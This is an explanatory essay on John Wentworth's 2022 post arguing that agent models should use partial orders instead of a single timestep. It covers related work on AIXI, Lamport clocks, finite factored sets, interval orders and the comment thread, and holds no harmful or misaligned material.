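# John Wentworth's "Against Time in Agent Models"

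## Agents, timesteps and partial orders before 2022

"Against Time in Agent Models" is a short post that the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth published in May 2022 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites that host much of the theoretical discussion of AI safety. It is about how to model an agent, which is anything that takes in information and acts towards a goal, such as an animal, a company or a program. Most mathematical models of agents use a single clock. Wentworth proposed dropping the clock and keeping only the before-and-after relations between events. The proposal is hard to understand without some older ideas about agents, computer networks, and cause and effect.

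### The agent loop

In the usual model, an agent receives an observation, updates its internal state and picks an action. The environment changes in response and returns a new observation, which begins the next timestep. This is a state-update model, in which the system has one overall state at each timestep and a fixed rule $f$ turns that state into the next one. The rule is written $s_{t+1} = f(s_t)$, where $s_t$ is the state of the agent and environment together.

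The purest example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised as a mathematical definition of ideal intelligence. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, numbers the cycles k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In cycle k the agent writes an action on a tape, the environment reads it and writes back an observation and a reward, and the agent reads those before cycle k + 1 begins. Each side also has a private work tape that the other cannot reach. AIXI picks its action by this formula:

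$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The letter q stands for any program that, run on a universal computer U with the agent's actions as input, would output the observations o and rewards r. A program of length ℓ(q) bits gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so each extra bit halves its weight. The bracket adds up the rewards from the present cycle k to the last cycle m. The alternating maxima and sums mean that the agent picks the best action, averages over the possible observations and rewards, then repeats this for each cycle to the end. No computer can evaluate the formula exactly. The subscripts matter most here because every action, observation and reward carries a cycle number, and the agent and environment share the numbering.

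Hutter noted that players in game theory often move simultaneously, while AIXI and its environment strictly alternate. He handled this by withholding the agent's action from the environment until the agent has received its next input. This gives the right answers for simultaneous moves, but the model still puts them in sequence.

The best-known complaint about such models came from Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI risk. Their *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees it only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, can hold every possible game in his head, and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, with no clearly defined inputs and outputs. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot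 store a full model of it. She can reason about herself and alter herself. She is made of the same kinds of parts as everything around her, and some of her parts may work against her. AIXI is like Alexei, but real agents are like Emmy and are usually called embedded agents.

Hutter had called AIXI "embedded in an arbitrary unknown environment", but only in the sense that it exchanges symbols with one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a problem with this setup. AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and AIXI itself is outside that class. It therefore cannot include a world containing a second AIXI among its hypotheses.

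None of Demski and Garrabrant's four complications concerns timesteps, and researchers can study embeddedness without questioning the use of timesteps. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions by the same rules as everything else. This partly removes the separation between agent and environment, but the history is still a single alternating string of actions and percepts. Wentworth thus questions a separate assumption. The idea that an agent has parts draws attention to that assumption, because if Emmy's parts are spread out, it is no longer obvious that she has one overall state at a given moment.

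### Orders, graphs and blankets

In a total order, one of any two different events comes before the other, as with numbered entries in a ledger. A partial order can leave some pairs with no before or after. When someone makes breakfast, for example, the water must boil before the tea brews, the bread must toast before anyone butters it, and both tea and toast must be ready before anyone carries the tray, but brewing the tea and buttering the toast have no set order.

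A directed acyclic graph, or DAG, is a set of points joined by arrows that never lead back to where they started. The breakfast steps form a DAG if an arrow runs from each step to the steps that need it. The points of any DAG can be listed in an order where every arrow goes from an earlier point to a later one. Most DAGs have more than one such order, and the breakfast DAG has six.

A causal model, in the tradition of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, adds probabilities to the graph. Each variable's value depends on its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and some independent noise. The model also defines interventions. Suppose rain or a sprinkler can wet a path, and a wet path makes people slip. If someone hoses the path down, the modeller cuts the arrows into "wet", sets that variable directly, and works out the consequences. More people slip, and the chance of rain stays the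 same.

A DAG shows which points are directly connected, while a partial order shows only which come before which. Every DAG yields a partial order, in which one point comes before another if a path of arrows leads from the first to the second, but different DAGs can yield the same order. For example, take rain → wet path → slipping, and add an arrow straight from rain to slipping, because rain also blurs people's glasses. The order stays the same, but the causal claim changes. In the original DAG, learning that it rained doesn't help predict slipping if you already know the path is wet, but with the extra arrow it can.

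The last term is the Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables inside it independent of those outside. If five people whisper a message down a line, someone who knows what the second and fourth heard can't better guess what the third heard by also asking the first or fifth. What the second and fourth heard is a Markov blanket around what the third heard.

### Lamport's partial order

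Computer science had to give up the single timeline decades before anyone suggested this for agents. Lamport's *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978) considers separate processes that communicate only by messages, where the delay of a message is not negligible compared with the time between events in one process. It defines "happened before" without a clock. Event a happened before event b if both belong to one process and a comes first there, if a is the sending of a message and b its receipt, or if a chain of such steps leads from a to b. Lamport calls two events concurrent when neither happened before the other. This means neither could have affected the other within the system, though an outside clock might show one well ahead of the other.

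Ignoring which events happened before others causes faults. Suppose a central scheduler grants a shared resource in the order requests reach it. Process 1 sends a request and then a message to process 2, which reads the message and sends its own request. If process 2's request arrives first, the scheduler serves process 2 first, even though process 1's request happened before it.

Lamport's solution is a logical clock. Each process keeps a counter, increases it between events, and stamps every outgoing message with the current value. When a process receives a message, it makes sure its own counter is higher than the stamp. If a happened before b, then a has a lower number than b. Breaking ties with an arbitrary ranking of the processes puts all events in a total order. Other clocks that obey the same rules can produce different total orders, because the events determine only the partial order.

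*Time, Clocks and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* explains how to build a state-update model, so Lamport should not be counted as an opponent of such models. Once all processes agree on a sequence of commands, each can run its own copy of the same machine, with one state and one rule for updating it. Lamport later remarked that he rarely met anyone who knew the paper discussed state machines. The method requires every process to receive every other's commands before it can proceed, and in the basic version a single failed process stops them all. Engineers can create a global state if they accept these constraints, but a brain or a company need not have one.

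The same note traces the insight to special relativity, in which observers can disagree about which of two events came first and agree only on which events could have influenced which others. Lamport's relation orders fewer pairs of events than the physical one, because he counts only the messages that processes actually send. He also assumes that the events inside any single process form a timeline, but he allows one computer to count as several processes (its central unit, memory, and input and output channels). Whether an agent has an inner timeline therefore depends in part on whether the modeller treats it as one process or as many.

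### Wentworth's causal diagrams

Wentworth came to DAGs from the problem of embedded agency. In 2019 he argued, in *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, that most of that problem reduces to abstraction, by which he means discarding information about a system while still being able to predict some of its behavior. For example, a street map of New York omits potholes but can still be used to work out distances. An agent smaller than its world has to rely on maps of this kind. To plan, it also has to ask what would happen if it took various actions, including ones it will not take. Wentworth reasoned that a map used to answer such counterfactual questions has to be a causal model, that the territory has to be one too, and that questions about the map have to match questions about the territory. The modeller also cannot treat the agent as a black box, because its parts may have goals of their own.

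One commenter doubted that the easy cases would carry over to the hard ones. A map that contains itself may need a different kind of belief from ordinary probabilities, because what it predicts can depend on the prediction. Wentworth still expected the answer to look like probability, but treated this as a research bet.

Also in 2019 he showed how to draw any computation as a causal diagram. His example is a short factorial program in which f(n) returns 1 when n is 0, and otherwise n times f(n − 1). Each call becomes a small cluster of points, with arrows showing which results feed into which, and the recursion becomes the same cluster repeated without end. Wentworth calls this repetition symmetry, and it allows a finite description to cover an infinite graph. Such a computation DAG gives counterfactuals a plain meaning. To find what f(5) would return if f(3) were 11, one sets f(3) to 11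 and follows the arrows, so f(4) becomes 44 and f(5) becomes 220. Wentworth thought the universe looks like a giant causal DAG with symmetry.

A reader objected that quantum physics rules this out at the finest scale, since distant measurements show correlations that no ordinary causal DAG of local events can reproduce. Wentworth answered that one could put the whole quantum wavefunction into the system's state and write down how it evolves. This fallback is itself a state-update model. The reader replied that the result is just a linear chain and gives up the world made of parts that Wentworth wanted. Wentworth maintained that the wavefunction has plenty of internal structure, though it doesn't line up neatly with space. The dispute probably matters little for agents of everyday size, and the reader agreed that useful approximate descriptions do look like causal DAGs.

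Wentworth explained the preference most directly to another reader, who was following his work on natural abstractions, the summaries of parts of the world that many different minds would use because they keep the information that matters far away. The reader thought of physics as a dynamical system, a state evolving under a rule, and asked how Wentworth got from there to causal networks. Wentworth replied that he started from the networks, because the equations of physics are generally local in space as well as time, and dynamical systems have no built-in notion of spatial locality. He added that scientists study one chunk of the universe rather than tracking its whole state, and look for the chunk's Markov blanket, the variables that shield it from everything else. The reader then asked whether a simulation in which each state x(t) determines x(t + 1) is itself a DAG, a chain with the same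 link repeated, and Wentworth agreed. DAGs are thus more general than dynamical systems, and someone who adopts them can still use all the old models.

### Garrabrant's loops

Garrabrant was also rethinking time for agents, for a reason unrelated to distance. His May 2021 MIRI post *Saving Time* starts from the idea that an agent lets the future affect the past, since it chooses actions based on their predicted consequences. A careless diagram of this has arrows that form a loop. In AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, a podcast interview from the same year, the host Daniel Filan gives the example of a move in Go. What will happen shapes the player's expectation, which shapes the move, which in turn shapes what happens.

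Garrabrant's solution is to separate the expectation from the event. The player's model is a coarse, abstract version of the outcome. It comes before the move, and the move comes before the fully detailed outcome. Pearl's graphs are poorly suited to representing this order. A coarse version of a variable is a deterministic function of the detailed one, so the natural arrow runs from detailed to coarse, but here the coarse version has to come first. Pearl's methods for inferring causes from statistics also work poorly when some variables are functions of others.

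Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, therefore gives up graphs and derives time from a finite set of possible worlds and a list of independent questions, called factors, whose answers together single out exactly one world. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value, and X comes before Y if the history of X is contained in the history of Y. If two coins are tossed and each coin is a factor, "Did the first land heads?" has a history of one factor and "Did they match?" has a history of two. The first coin therefore comes before the match, but the two coins have no order between them. A coarse version of a variable depends on no factors that the detailed version doesn't, so it can never come later, as the Go player's expectation required.

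The time order therefore depends on the choice of factors. If "first coin" and "match" are the factors instead, the second coin comes after the match. Garrabrant hopes to infer the factors from data, since variables that share no factor must be statistically independent. This works with biased coins, but with two fair coins the match is independent of each coin, and he acknowledges that the data then can't be used to choose between the two descriptions. He also notes that his relation captures only ancestry, without parents and children, and he sees this as a step towards handling continuous time. Wentworth's diagrams keep the arrows from parent to child, which show which parts of the world directly affect which others.

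## The argument of the May 2022 post

*Against Time in Agent Models* (Wentworth, 2022) opens with a bug in a web server rather than with agents. The post takes about three minutes to read and is mostly about databases.

### The broken cache

A server handles many requests in parallel. Suppose a database field holds "foo", and a cache, a quick-access copy, is supposed to hold the field's latest value. Two processes are running. Process 1 writes "bar" to the field and then to the cache, overwriting both. Process 2 reads the field and then copies whatever it found into the cache.

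Process 1 writes the field (W1) and then updates the cache (C1), while process 2 reads the field (R2) and then updates the cache (C2). Nothing coordinates the two processes, so their steps can occur in six orders. C1 can go in three places if W1 comes before both of process 2's steps, two if W1 falls between them, and one if W1 comes after both. Wentworth spells out only the bad ordering.

| Order of the steps | Process 2 reads | Cache ends up as | Does it match the field? |
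|---|---|---|---|
| W1, C1, R2, C2 | bar | bar | yes |
| W1, R2, C1, C2 | bar | bar | yes |
| W1, R2, C2, C1 | bar | bar | yes |
| R2, C2, W1, C1 | foo | bar | yes |
| R2, W1, C2, C1 | foo | bar | yes |
| R2, W1, C1, C2 | foo | foo | **no** |

The field ends up as "bar" every time. The cache goes wrong only when process 2 reads "foo" before the change and saves it after process 1 has saved the new value. Programmers call this a race condition, a fault in which the result of parallel processes depends on the order in which their steps run. One of the six possible orderings causes the fault, but the orderings need not be equally likely. Both of process 1's steps have to happen between process 2's steps, so if that gap is short, the fault may be very rare and hard to find.

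Wentworth draws on a rule of thumb from distributed programming, that "there is no synchronous time". A state-update model can describe each process alone but not the two together, because a fixed update rule can't give two outputs for one input. At the start, when the field contains "foo" and neither process has started, the next event could be W1 or R2, and nothing in the database or the two programs determines which.

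### The proof

Wentworth then gives a short proof that no single time dimension can accurately represent this system. It uses three of the four steps:

- W1 has no guaranteed order relative to R2, so the best a timeline can do is put them at the same time.
- C1 has no guaranteed order relative to R2 either, so the timeline has to put those two at the same time as well.
- C1 definitely comes after W1, so W1 and C1 can't be at the same time.

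If W1 and C1 both happen at the same time as R2, they happen at the same time as each other, which contradicts W1 coming before C1 in process 1. So we can't give every step x a number t(x) such that x comes before y exactly when t(x) < t(y). Unordered steps would need equal numbers, so t(W1) = t(R2) = t(C1), but process 1 requires t(W1) < t(C1).

A partial order that such numbers can represent is called a weak order. Kierstead and Trotter (2000), in *Interval orders and dimension*, state that a partial order is weak exactly when it does not contain two elements in order and a third that is unordered relative to both. W1, C1 and R2 form this pattern, so Wentworth found the only obstacle to placing a finite partial order on a timeline of this sort.

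The proof rules out a clock model in which several updates may share a tick and updates in different ticks are always in order. Koutny and Mikulski (2024), in *Quasi-stratified Order Semantics of Concurrency*, call this a stratified order, because the events form layers. The ordinary agent loop is like this if several parts of the agent can update within one timestep. But the proof depends on treating "no guaranteed order" as "at the same time", and on assuming that if step A is at the same time as step B, and B is at the same time as step C, then A is at the same time as C.

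### From servers to agents

Wentworth next extends the idea from software to any system that is spread out in space and does many things in parallel. Both an embedded agent, which consists of parts, and its environment are such systems. He therefore represents the two together as one computation DAG, in which every point is a self-contained local computation, and calls one chunk of it "the agent".

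A company with two offices is a simple example. Each office handles its own orders in sequence, and the offices exchange a few messages a day. The nodes of the DAG are the computations done by clerks, customers and suppliers, and the arrows show which results feed into which. The company is the chunk of the DAG containing the clerks' computations. This description doesn't have to specify the state of the whole company at 3:15, and neither office uses that information.

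The Cartesian boundary, the interface between agent and environment, is then a Markov blanket in the DAG. Wentworth calls this "not-quite-right" but a good place to start, and leaves the explanation for later work.

Wentworth moves from servers to physical systems in only a few sentences, and this step needs more support. In the server example, "no guaranteed order" means that the order can vary between runs, so a programmer can't rely on W1 coming before R2. But in any particular run on one machine, one of them normally does come first. A brain can likewise have a timeline despite being spread out in space. Light crosses a human head in less than a nanosecond and a neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, so there is almost always a fact about which of two firings came first.

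The brain supports Wentworth's conclusion better than the database does, because it has no mechanism that makes every part wait for every other part before the next update. The order in which two distant neurons fire also makes no difference unless a signal from the first can reach the second in time to affect its firing. This is close to Lamport's definition of concurrent events.

### Steps that take time

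The proof assumes that each step happens at an instant. If steps instead last for a while, and two steps count as unordered when they overlap, then being unordered is not transitive. A lunch from noon to two can overlap a phone call at 12:15 and another at 1:30, though the calls don't overlap each other. In *Interval Order Synthesis of EN-Systems with Read and Mutex Arcs*, Koutny, Mikulski and Pietkiewicz-Koutny draw the same distinction between models of parallel systems. Simultaneity has to be transitive in models built from layers, but it doesn't have to be in models built from intervals.

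The three steps in the proof fit on one timeline if each step is an interval. Using numbers from an example by Kierstead and Trotter, let W1 run from 2 to 3, C1 from 4 to 5, and R2 from 1 to 6. W1 finishes before C1 starts, and R2 overlaps both. The post's argument therefore has a gap if it is read as a proof that no single timeline will work.

Adding the fourth step closes it. Suppose all four steps had intervals, with no order between the processes. C2 would have to start by the time W1 ends, because otherwise W1 would come before C2. Likewise C1 would have to start by the time R2 ends. Together with the order inside each process, this gives

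$$\text{end}(R2) < \text{start}(C2) \le \text{end}(W1) < \text{start}(C1) \le \text{end}(R2)$$

so R2 would have to end before it ends. The textbook Applied Combinatorics, in *Interval Orders*, gives the same argument for any two separate chains of two. Peter Fishburn proved in 1970 that this pattern is the only obstacle. As Hazewinkel, in *Interval order*, states the theorem, a partial order can be drawn as intervals on a line if and only if it nowhere contains two such chains with no order between them. The server example is precisely two such chains. Wentworth's conclusion is right about his own example, then, though he needed C2 to prove it in this stronger form.

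Koutny and Mikulski, however, cite an observation, which they credit to Wiener, that the steps of any run a single observer can watch must fit on a line as intervals. Someone timing the server's steps would therefore never see the four-step pattern in a single run. On one run R2 might finish before C1 starts, and on another W1 might finish before C2 starts. The partial order describes what the runs have in common, so a defender of timelines can reply that each run still has a timeline.

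### A timeline for every run

The defender can allow several possible timelines instead of one. The update rule then takes an extra input $u_t$ that specifies which process moves next, so that $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, u_t)$. If the modeller leaves $u_t$ open, the model produces all six orderings, and in each of them the system has one overall state at a time. Computer scientists call this approach interleaving. The modeller could also include the machine's timing hardware in the state, so that the rule again determines which process moves next.

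Replacing a partial order with the set of all total orders compatible with it appears to lose no information. By a theorem of Edward Szpilrajn, which Koutny and Mikulski use, the partial order is the intersection of those total orders. In the server example, W1 comes before C1 and R2 comes before C2 in all six orderings, but every other pair appears in both orders, so comparing the orderings recovers exactly the partial order Wentworth wanted. Two of them are enough, one with all of process 1 first and one with all of process 2 first.

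This is the strongest objection to the post, and it means that Wentworth's claim that the state-update model "no longer works" is too strong. Although a model with one fixed timeline doesn't work, engineers routinely use models that work by having a timeline for each possible run. Pratt, a longtime advocate of partial-order models, concedes in *Transition and Cancellation in Concurrency and Branching Time* (2003) that the traditional state-based view is enough for checking software and hardware.

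The timelines contain distinctions that the system lacks. Ten independent steps can run in 3,628,800 orders. An interleaving model treats each order as a different run, while the partial order is just ten points with no arrows. The difference matters in practice for model checkers, which search a program's possible runs for faults, because many of those runs are equivalent. Modern checkers try to explore only one run from each equivalent group, as de Colnet, Meel and Mathur (2025) explain in *Counting and Sampling Traces in Regular Languages*. Two runs belong to the same group if swapping neighboring independent steps turns one into the other. *Towards Efficient Verification of Parallel Applications with Mc SimGrid* (2025) defines two steps as independent, roughly, if neither can enable or disable the other and their order doesn't affect the final result.

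However, this answer does little to simplify the server example. C1 and R2 touch different things, so the orderings W1, C1, R2, C2 and W1, R2, C1, C2 are equivalent. W1 and C2 also touch different things, so R2, C2, W1, C1 is equivalent to R2, W1, C2, C1. That reduces the six orderings to four groups. The rule can't reduce them further, because W1 and R2 use the same field and C1 and C2 use the same cache. The ordering that breaks the cache is in a group of its own. The example is memorable because order matters in it, but that also makes it weak support for a model that leaves order out, and one commenter on the post based an objection on this. The case for the model is much stronger with something like the company, where most of what one office does has no effect on the other that day.

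Pratt has another objection to interleaving that is more directly relevant to agents. Interleaving treats "a and b in parallel" as "a then b, or b then a", which is harmless only if each step is indivisible. Suppose a step can be waiting, under way or finished. Two parallel steps then have nine possible combinations of states, but two steps that take turns have eight, because they can never both be under way.

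In *Equivalence Notions for Concurrent Systems and Refinement of Actions*, van Glabbeek and Goltz describe what happens when a more detailed description splits *a* into *a1* followed by *a2*. The parallel system can now do *a1*, *b*, *a2*. The system that takes turns can't, because it has to finish *a* before starting *b*, or the reverse. The two systems are identical in an interleaving model, but the split reveals that they were already different. Van Glabbeek and Goltz prove that systems with the same set of partially ordered runs still have the same set after the splitting. They quote Pratt's earlier remark that an event can be "atomic from one point of view and compound from another".

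An action can be described at different levels of detail. Picking up a cup is one step in a plan and also hundreds of small muscle movements in the arm, and someone modelling an agent made of parts will want to move between those descriptions. A defender of interleaving can avoid the problem by starting with the smallest steps, but then has to know in advance how small those steps must be. Partial orders don't always solve the problem either. Van Glabbeek and Goltz also examined stricter comparisons that record when a system makes its choices, and several of those based on partial orders failed the same test, though the strongest passed.

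Pratt also questions the assumption that one referee can settle every dispute about what happened first. A ruling may come too late to be useful, or the referee may have too many disputes to handle. This weakens the reply based on Wiener's single observer. An outsider with good instruments might put a brain's events on a timeline, but no part of the brain has that timeline.

Models can contain unwanted order even when researchers try to avoid it. Higher-dimensional automata are geometric models that represent simultaneous events directly, so two parallel steps form a filled square instead of two routes around its edge. But the standard version lists simultaneous events in a fixed order. Zouari (2026), in *Forgetting Event Order in Higher-Dimensional Automata*, points out that a logical formula can therefore accept "a alongside b" and reject "b alongside a", though no observation could tell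 them apart. Zouari's alternative keeps only which events precede which and which run together. The listing order causes the same kind of trouble as a timeline would, because the model separates things that are the same in the system.

### From a partial order to a model of agents

With the fourth step added, Wentworth's argument proves that one fixed timeline misdescribes a system of independent processes. He presents DAGs as the better language for agents only as a proposal, writing that he "usually" pictures agents this way. The post has no theorem about agents, no definition of a goal or a choice, and no case in which a state-update model wrongly predicts what an agent will do. He concludes only that computation DAGs make it possible to talk about agents without imposing synchronous time.

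A reader can accept partial orders without accepting the rest of Wentworth's argument. He treats partial orders, DAGs and causal models as interchangeable, but different DAGs can produce the same partial order, and a causal model also needs rules for noise and interventions. The server example doesn't supply these rules. The reasons for wanting them come from his earlier work on abstraction.

Computer science also has several other ways of describing parallel systems, and Pratt explains why one partial order is often not enough. A partially ordered run contains no choice, because every branch in the diagram happens. Describing a system that may do either of two things requires a set of such runs, or a richer structure that also marks which events exclude each other. Agents constantly face such choices. A computation DAG can represent some of them as values, so that one point holds "left"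 or "right" and the arrows stay where they are. This works as long as the choice doesn't change which later computations take place or which results feed into them.

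## How commenters responded

The thread under Wentworth's post has 13 comments. Wentworth replied to only one reader, Gurkenglas, and did not answer the most direct objection, which came from Leon Lang.

### Timing in a causal model

Lang thought the server example didn't fit the model that Wentworth drew from it. In the example, what process 2 reads depends on when it reads. A standard causal model, like the one *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) describes, can't represent this, because its arrows are the same on every run and its independent noise can't depend on the order of other events.

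The server breaks the rule that noise must be independent. If its six orderings are equally likely, process 2 reads "foo" half the time and writes to the cache last half the time. The cache goes wrong when both happen, which would be on a quarter of runs if the noise were independent. But it goes wrong on only a sixth of runs, because a process that reads early also tends to write early.

Lang had a related worry about the Cartesian boundary. If any part of the agent can write something that any part of the environment can read, and vice versa, the variables at the visible interface no longer screen off the agent from the environment.

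In a later edit, Lang wrote that he had probably misread the post. He said Wentworth did seem to intend a causal model with independent noise but hadn't explained how to build one. This reading is fair to Wentworth, and the missing explanation is a real gap in the post.

One way to fill the gap is to turn the arrival times into variables. Let $T_{W1}$ and $T_{R2}$ be the times at which process 1's write and process 2's read reach the database field, and let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the delays before each process writes to the cache. The rest follows from fixed equations:

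$$\text{value read} = \begin{cases}\text{bar} & \text{if } T_{W1} < T_{R2}\\ \text{foo} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$\text{final cache} = \begin{cases}\text{bar} & \text{if } T_{W1}+D_1 > T_{R2}+D_2\\ \text{value read} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the read arrives at 1 millisecond and the write at 2, and process 2 has a delay of 4 milliseconds and process 1 a delay of 1. Process 2 reads "foo" and saves it at 5 milliseconds, after process 1 saved "bar" at 3, so the cache is wrong. If we intervene and cut process 2's delay to 1.5, it saves "foo" at 2.5, process 1 overwrites it at 3, and the cache is right. The same graph produces all six orderings when the numbers change. The noise can also be independent, unless something like a busy server slows both processes. In that case, the server's load becomes another variable.

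This requires clocks, but only local ones. The field and the cache each need to register which request reached them first. Their clocks have to run at the same rate but don't have to show the same time, since adding an hour to both arrival times at the cache doesn't change which is later. The arrows also no longer show whether W1 came before R2, because that order now depends on the variables' values.

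Causal modellers had met this problem before. In *Causes and Explanations*, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl discuss Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, so Billy's has nothing to hit. One diagram has an arrow from Suzy's hit to Billy's, but the arrow would have to point the other way if Billy threw first. Their alternative uses separate variables for each moment. The bottle is hit at a given moment if anyone throws then and the bottle wasn't already broken.

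A modeller can also use one clock for the whole system, although the server needs one only where its processes interact. Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2025) do this in *Temporal Causal Reasoning with (Non-Recursive) Structural Equation Models*, recomputing every variable at each timestep from the previous step's values. This lets them model feedback loops and treatments that work only if given on two consecutive days, but it produces the kind of state-update model that Wentworth wanted to avoid.

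The arrival times also help with Lang's worry about the boundary. Whatever slowed process 1 down affects the rest of the system only through the arrival times of its two writes, so those two times form a Markov blanket around its inner workings. Finding a small blanket is harder in a large system, because a fixed graph needs an arrow for every read that might happen. In a company where any clerk may phone any customer, the blanket could be almost as big as the company.

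### Weak memory

Ramana Kumar suggested that timelines may fit reality even less well than the post implies. In Kumar's example, two programs share two memory locations, X and Y, which both start at 0. The first program writes 1 to X and then reads Y, while the second writes 1 to Y and then reads X. Each saves what it read in a register, a small store inside the processor. Both registers can end up holding 0.

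No interleaving of the four steps gives this result. One of the writes has to come first. If the write to X comes first, the second program still has to write to Y before it reads X, so it will find a 1 in X. If the write to Y comes first, the first program will find a 1 in Y for the same reason.

Real processors sometimes produce two zeros anyway. In *Relaxed Memory*, Sewell and Flur (2026) report that this typically happened in 14 runs in a million on an x86 processor, the type in most desktop computers. On the chip in an iPhone 7, it happened in about 7.1 million runs in 1.2 billion, or 0.6%. One likely cause is that a processor puts its writes in a private queue and carries on working before they reach shared memory, so both programs can read the old values while both writes are still waiting. A processor that runs its instructions out of order could produce the same result.

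Kumar distinguished three cases. In the simplest, there is only one possible order and everyone knows it. In the second, called sequential consistency, each process knows the order of its own steps but not how they interleave with other processes' steps. Kumar put Wentworth's server in this second case. In the third, called weak memory, the results may not fit any interleaving.

This is a problem for anyone who defends timelines by giving each run its own, and Wentworth's graphs have the same problem. The first program wrote to X and then read Y, while the second wrote to Y and then read X. Both reads returned 0, so each came before the other program's write to the same variable. Following these orderings from the write to X leads back to the write to X, so the four steps can't form a DAG either.

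Kumar explained that the steps aren't really indivisible. If we split each write into leaving the processor and arriving in memory, the loop disappears, because both writes leave, then both reads happen, and then both writes arrive. This sequence is a valid timeline as well as a valid DAG. Weak memory therefore shows the problem with choosing events that are too coarse, which affects Wentworth's model as much as its rival.

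Maxwell Clarke replied that for agency it makes more sense to think about DAGs of events than about reads and writes. Physics at the lowest level has cause and effect but nothing like a memory with labelled locations, though Clarke allowed that brains might. Using DAGs of events works if the events are small enough. But people who model agents usually want larger ones, such as remembering an appointment, and those may well hide the sort of delay that caused Kumar's loop.

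Clarke was more interested in causal consistency, a guarantee that every copy of some data shows causally related changes in the right order. In a group chat with this guarantee, nobody sees an answer before the question, but two people may see unrelated messages in different orders. Clarke described it as the strongest guarantee that copies can maintain when messages between them are slow or cut off. Clarke thought minds and alignment strategies should be made to work under it. An agent trained across many machines might come to work this way naturally. Clarke offered no example of an alignment strategy that would fail without it.

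### Nesov's logical time

The comment with the most votes, by Vladimir Nesov, proposed a different kind of order, which ranks partial observations by how much information they give. Suppose a program prints a number one digit at a time. The observation "3.14" comes later in the order than "3.1" because it gives the same digits plus one more. "3.1" and "3.2" are not ordered relative to each other, since adding digits to one can't produce the other.

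Mathematicians call this the specialization order. It comes from topology, which describes a space by its points and certain collections of points called open sets. Point y comes after point x if every open set that contains x also contains y. Nesov treats the points as partial observations and the open sets as statements about them, so a statement that is true at one point stays true at every later point. "The second digit is 1" qualifies, but "the program has printed exactly two digits" doesn't, because the next digit makes it false. Scott domains, which computer scientists use to describe what programs compute, have this structure.

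Nesov called the order "logical time", a phrase that Abram Demski had introduced to readers in *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018). Demski's example is a chess player who imagines moving a bishop, sees that it loses, and plays something else. The imagined game is logically earlier than the real one because the real game depends on how the imagined one turned out. Demski meant logical time as an informal aid to intuition and said he wasn't interested in defining it formally.

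Nesov hoped that a formal version would help with decisions. If an agent uses only statements that stay true as logical time advances, its decisions can't overturn what it already knows. An agent that reasons from its own moment of decision, without using what comes later, might also avoid spurious proofs, a known problem for agents that reason about their own code. For example, an agent might prove that taking $10 would leave it with nothing, and turn the money down because of the proof. That makes the assumption that it takes the $10 false, and since anything follows from a false assumption, the proof is valid.

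Nesov also distinguished two ways of knowing less about a computation. One is to be at an earlier logical time, as someone who has seen only "3.1" is compared with someone who has seen "3.14". The other is to have a vaguer statement about the same output, such as that the third digit is even. Nesov thought discussions of decision theory usually conflate the two.

Demski followed the first step and then got lost. He asked which statements count as valid over time, how anyone could allow only those before knowing which will fail, and why anyone would want to. He also asked how the proposal compares with finite factored sets and Cartesian frames, Garrabrant's two attempts to derive something like time from more basic ingredients. Cartesian frames describe an agent by a table of its options against the environment's, with a possible world in each cell. Demski cared about how well a modelling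 language captures what it is meant to model.

Nesov answered the question about validity by saying that the definition of the order guarantees that statements stay true, but did not give the comparison with Garrabrant. On how well the language would model agents, Nesov admitted to having "nothing, just a sense of direction and a lot of theory to study". Even so, Nesov had come to like the idea more. In a 2021 comment on *Saving Time*, Garrabrant's MIRI post, Nesov had called time in decision-making mostly an artifact of how people compute solutions. In May 2022 Nesov added a note to that comment, saying that perhaps agents should reason in a way that respects logical time.

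Gordon Seidoh Worley thought Wentworth was trying to get at the same insight as logical time in a different way. Logical time and the order of physical influence in Wentworth's graph are both partial orders, but they can run in opposite directions. As Demski describes it, an agent that predicts an event is trying to get later than the event in logical time, even though the prediction comes first in physical time. Wentworth's graph contains both the predicting computation and the computation it predicts, with arrows for physical influence. The post doesn't explain how to get the logical order from those arrows.

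### Clocks, relativity and loops

Worley's other comparison, with vector clocks, is closer to what the post is about. Engineers use vector clocks when they can't synchronize ordinary clocks well, because, as *Inductive diagrams for causal reasoning* (2023) explains, machines' clocks may drift apart and messages take varying times to arrive. A vector clock is a list of counters, one for each process. A process raises its own counter at every step and sends the whole list with each message, and the receiver keeps the higher number for each process. One event happened before another if none of its numbers is higher and at least one is lower. Lamport's single counter can't show whether one event happened before another, because two unrelated events may also have different numbers.

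In the server, W1 gets the list (1, 0), C1 gets (2, 0), R2 gets (0, 1) and C2 gets (0, 2). Neither W1 nor R2 comes first, since each has one higher number. *A Model for Coherent Distributed Memory For Race Condition Detection* (2011) treats this as a sign of a race condition if both steps use the same data and at least one of them changes it. W1 and R2 meet those conditions, and so do C1 and C2. A programmer could therefore find the fault on any run, including the five orderings in which the cache comes out right. This is a stronger case for partial orders than anything in the post, because a timeline of one of those five runs would not reveal the fault.

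Worley added that even a single program needs partial orders if its loops and branches depend on inputs that nobody knows in advance. Much program verification does need partial orders, but they often rank descriptions of the program by precision, which makes them more like Nesov's order than Wentworth's.

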